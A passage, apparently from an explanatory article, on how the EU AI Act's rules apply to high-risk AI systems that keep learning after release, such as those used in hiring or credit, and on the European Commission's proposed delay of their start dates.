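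The rule applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and only if they continue to learn after release. A theorem prover that improves inside a laboratory would normally not be covered. The rule doesn't require a particular method, so a developer could use re-checking, audits, promotion gates or a combination.

The act originally set August 2, 2026, as the date its rules for most high-risk systems would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether a system must already comply depends on its category and the final form of that delay.
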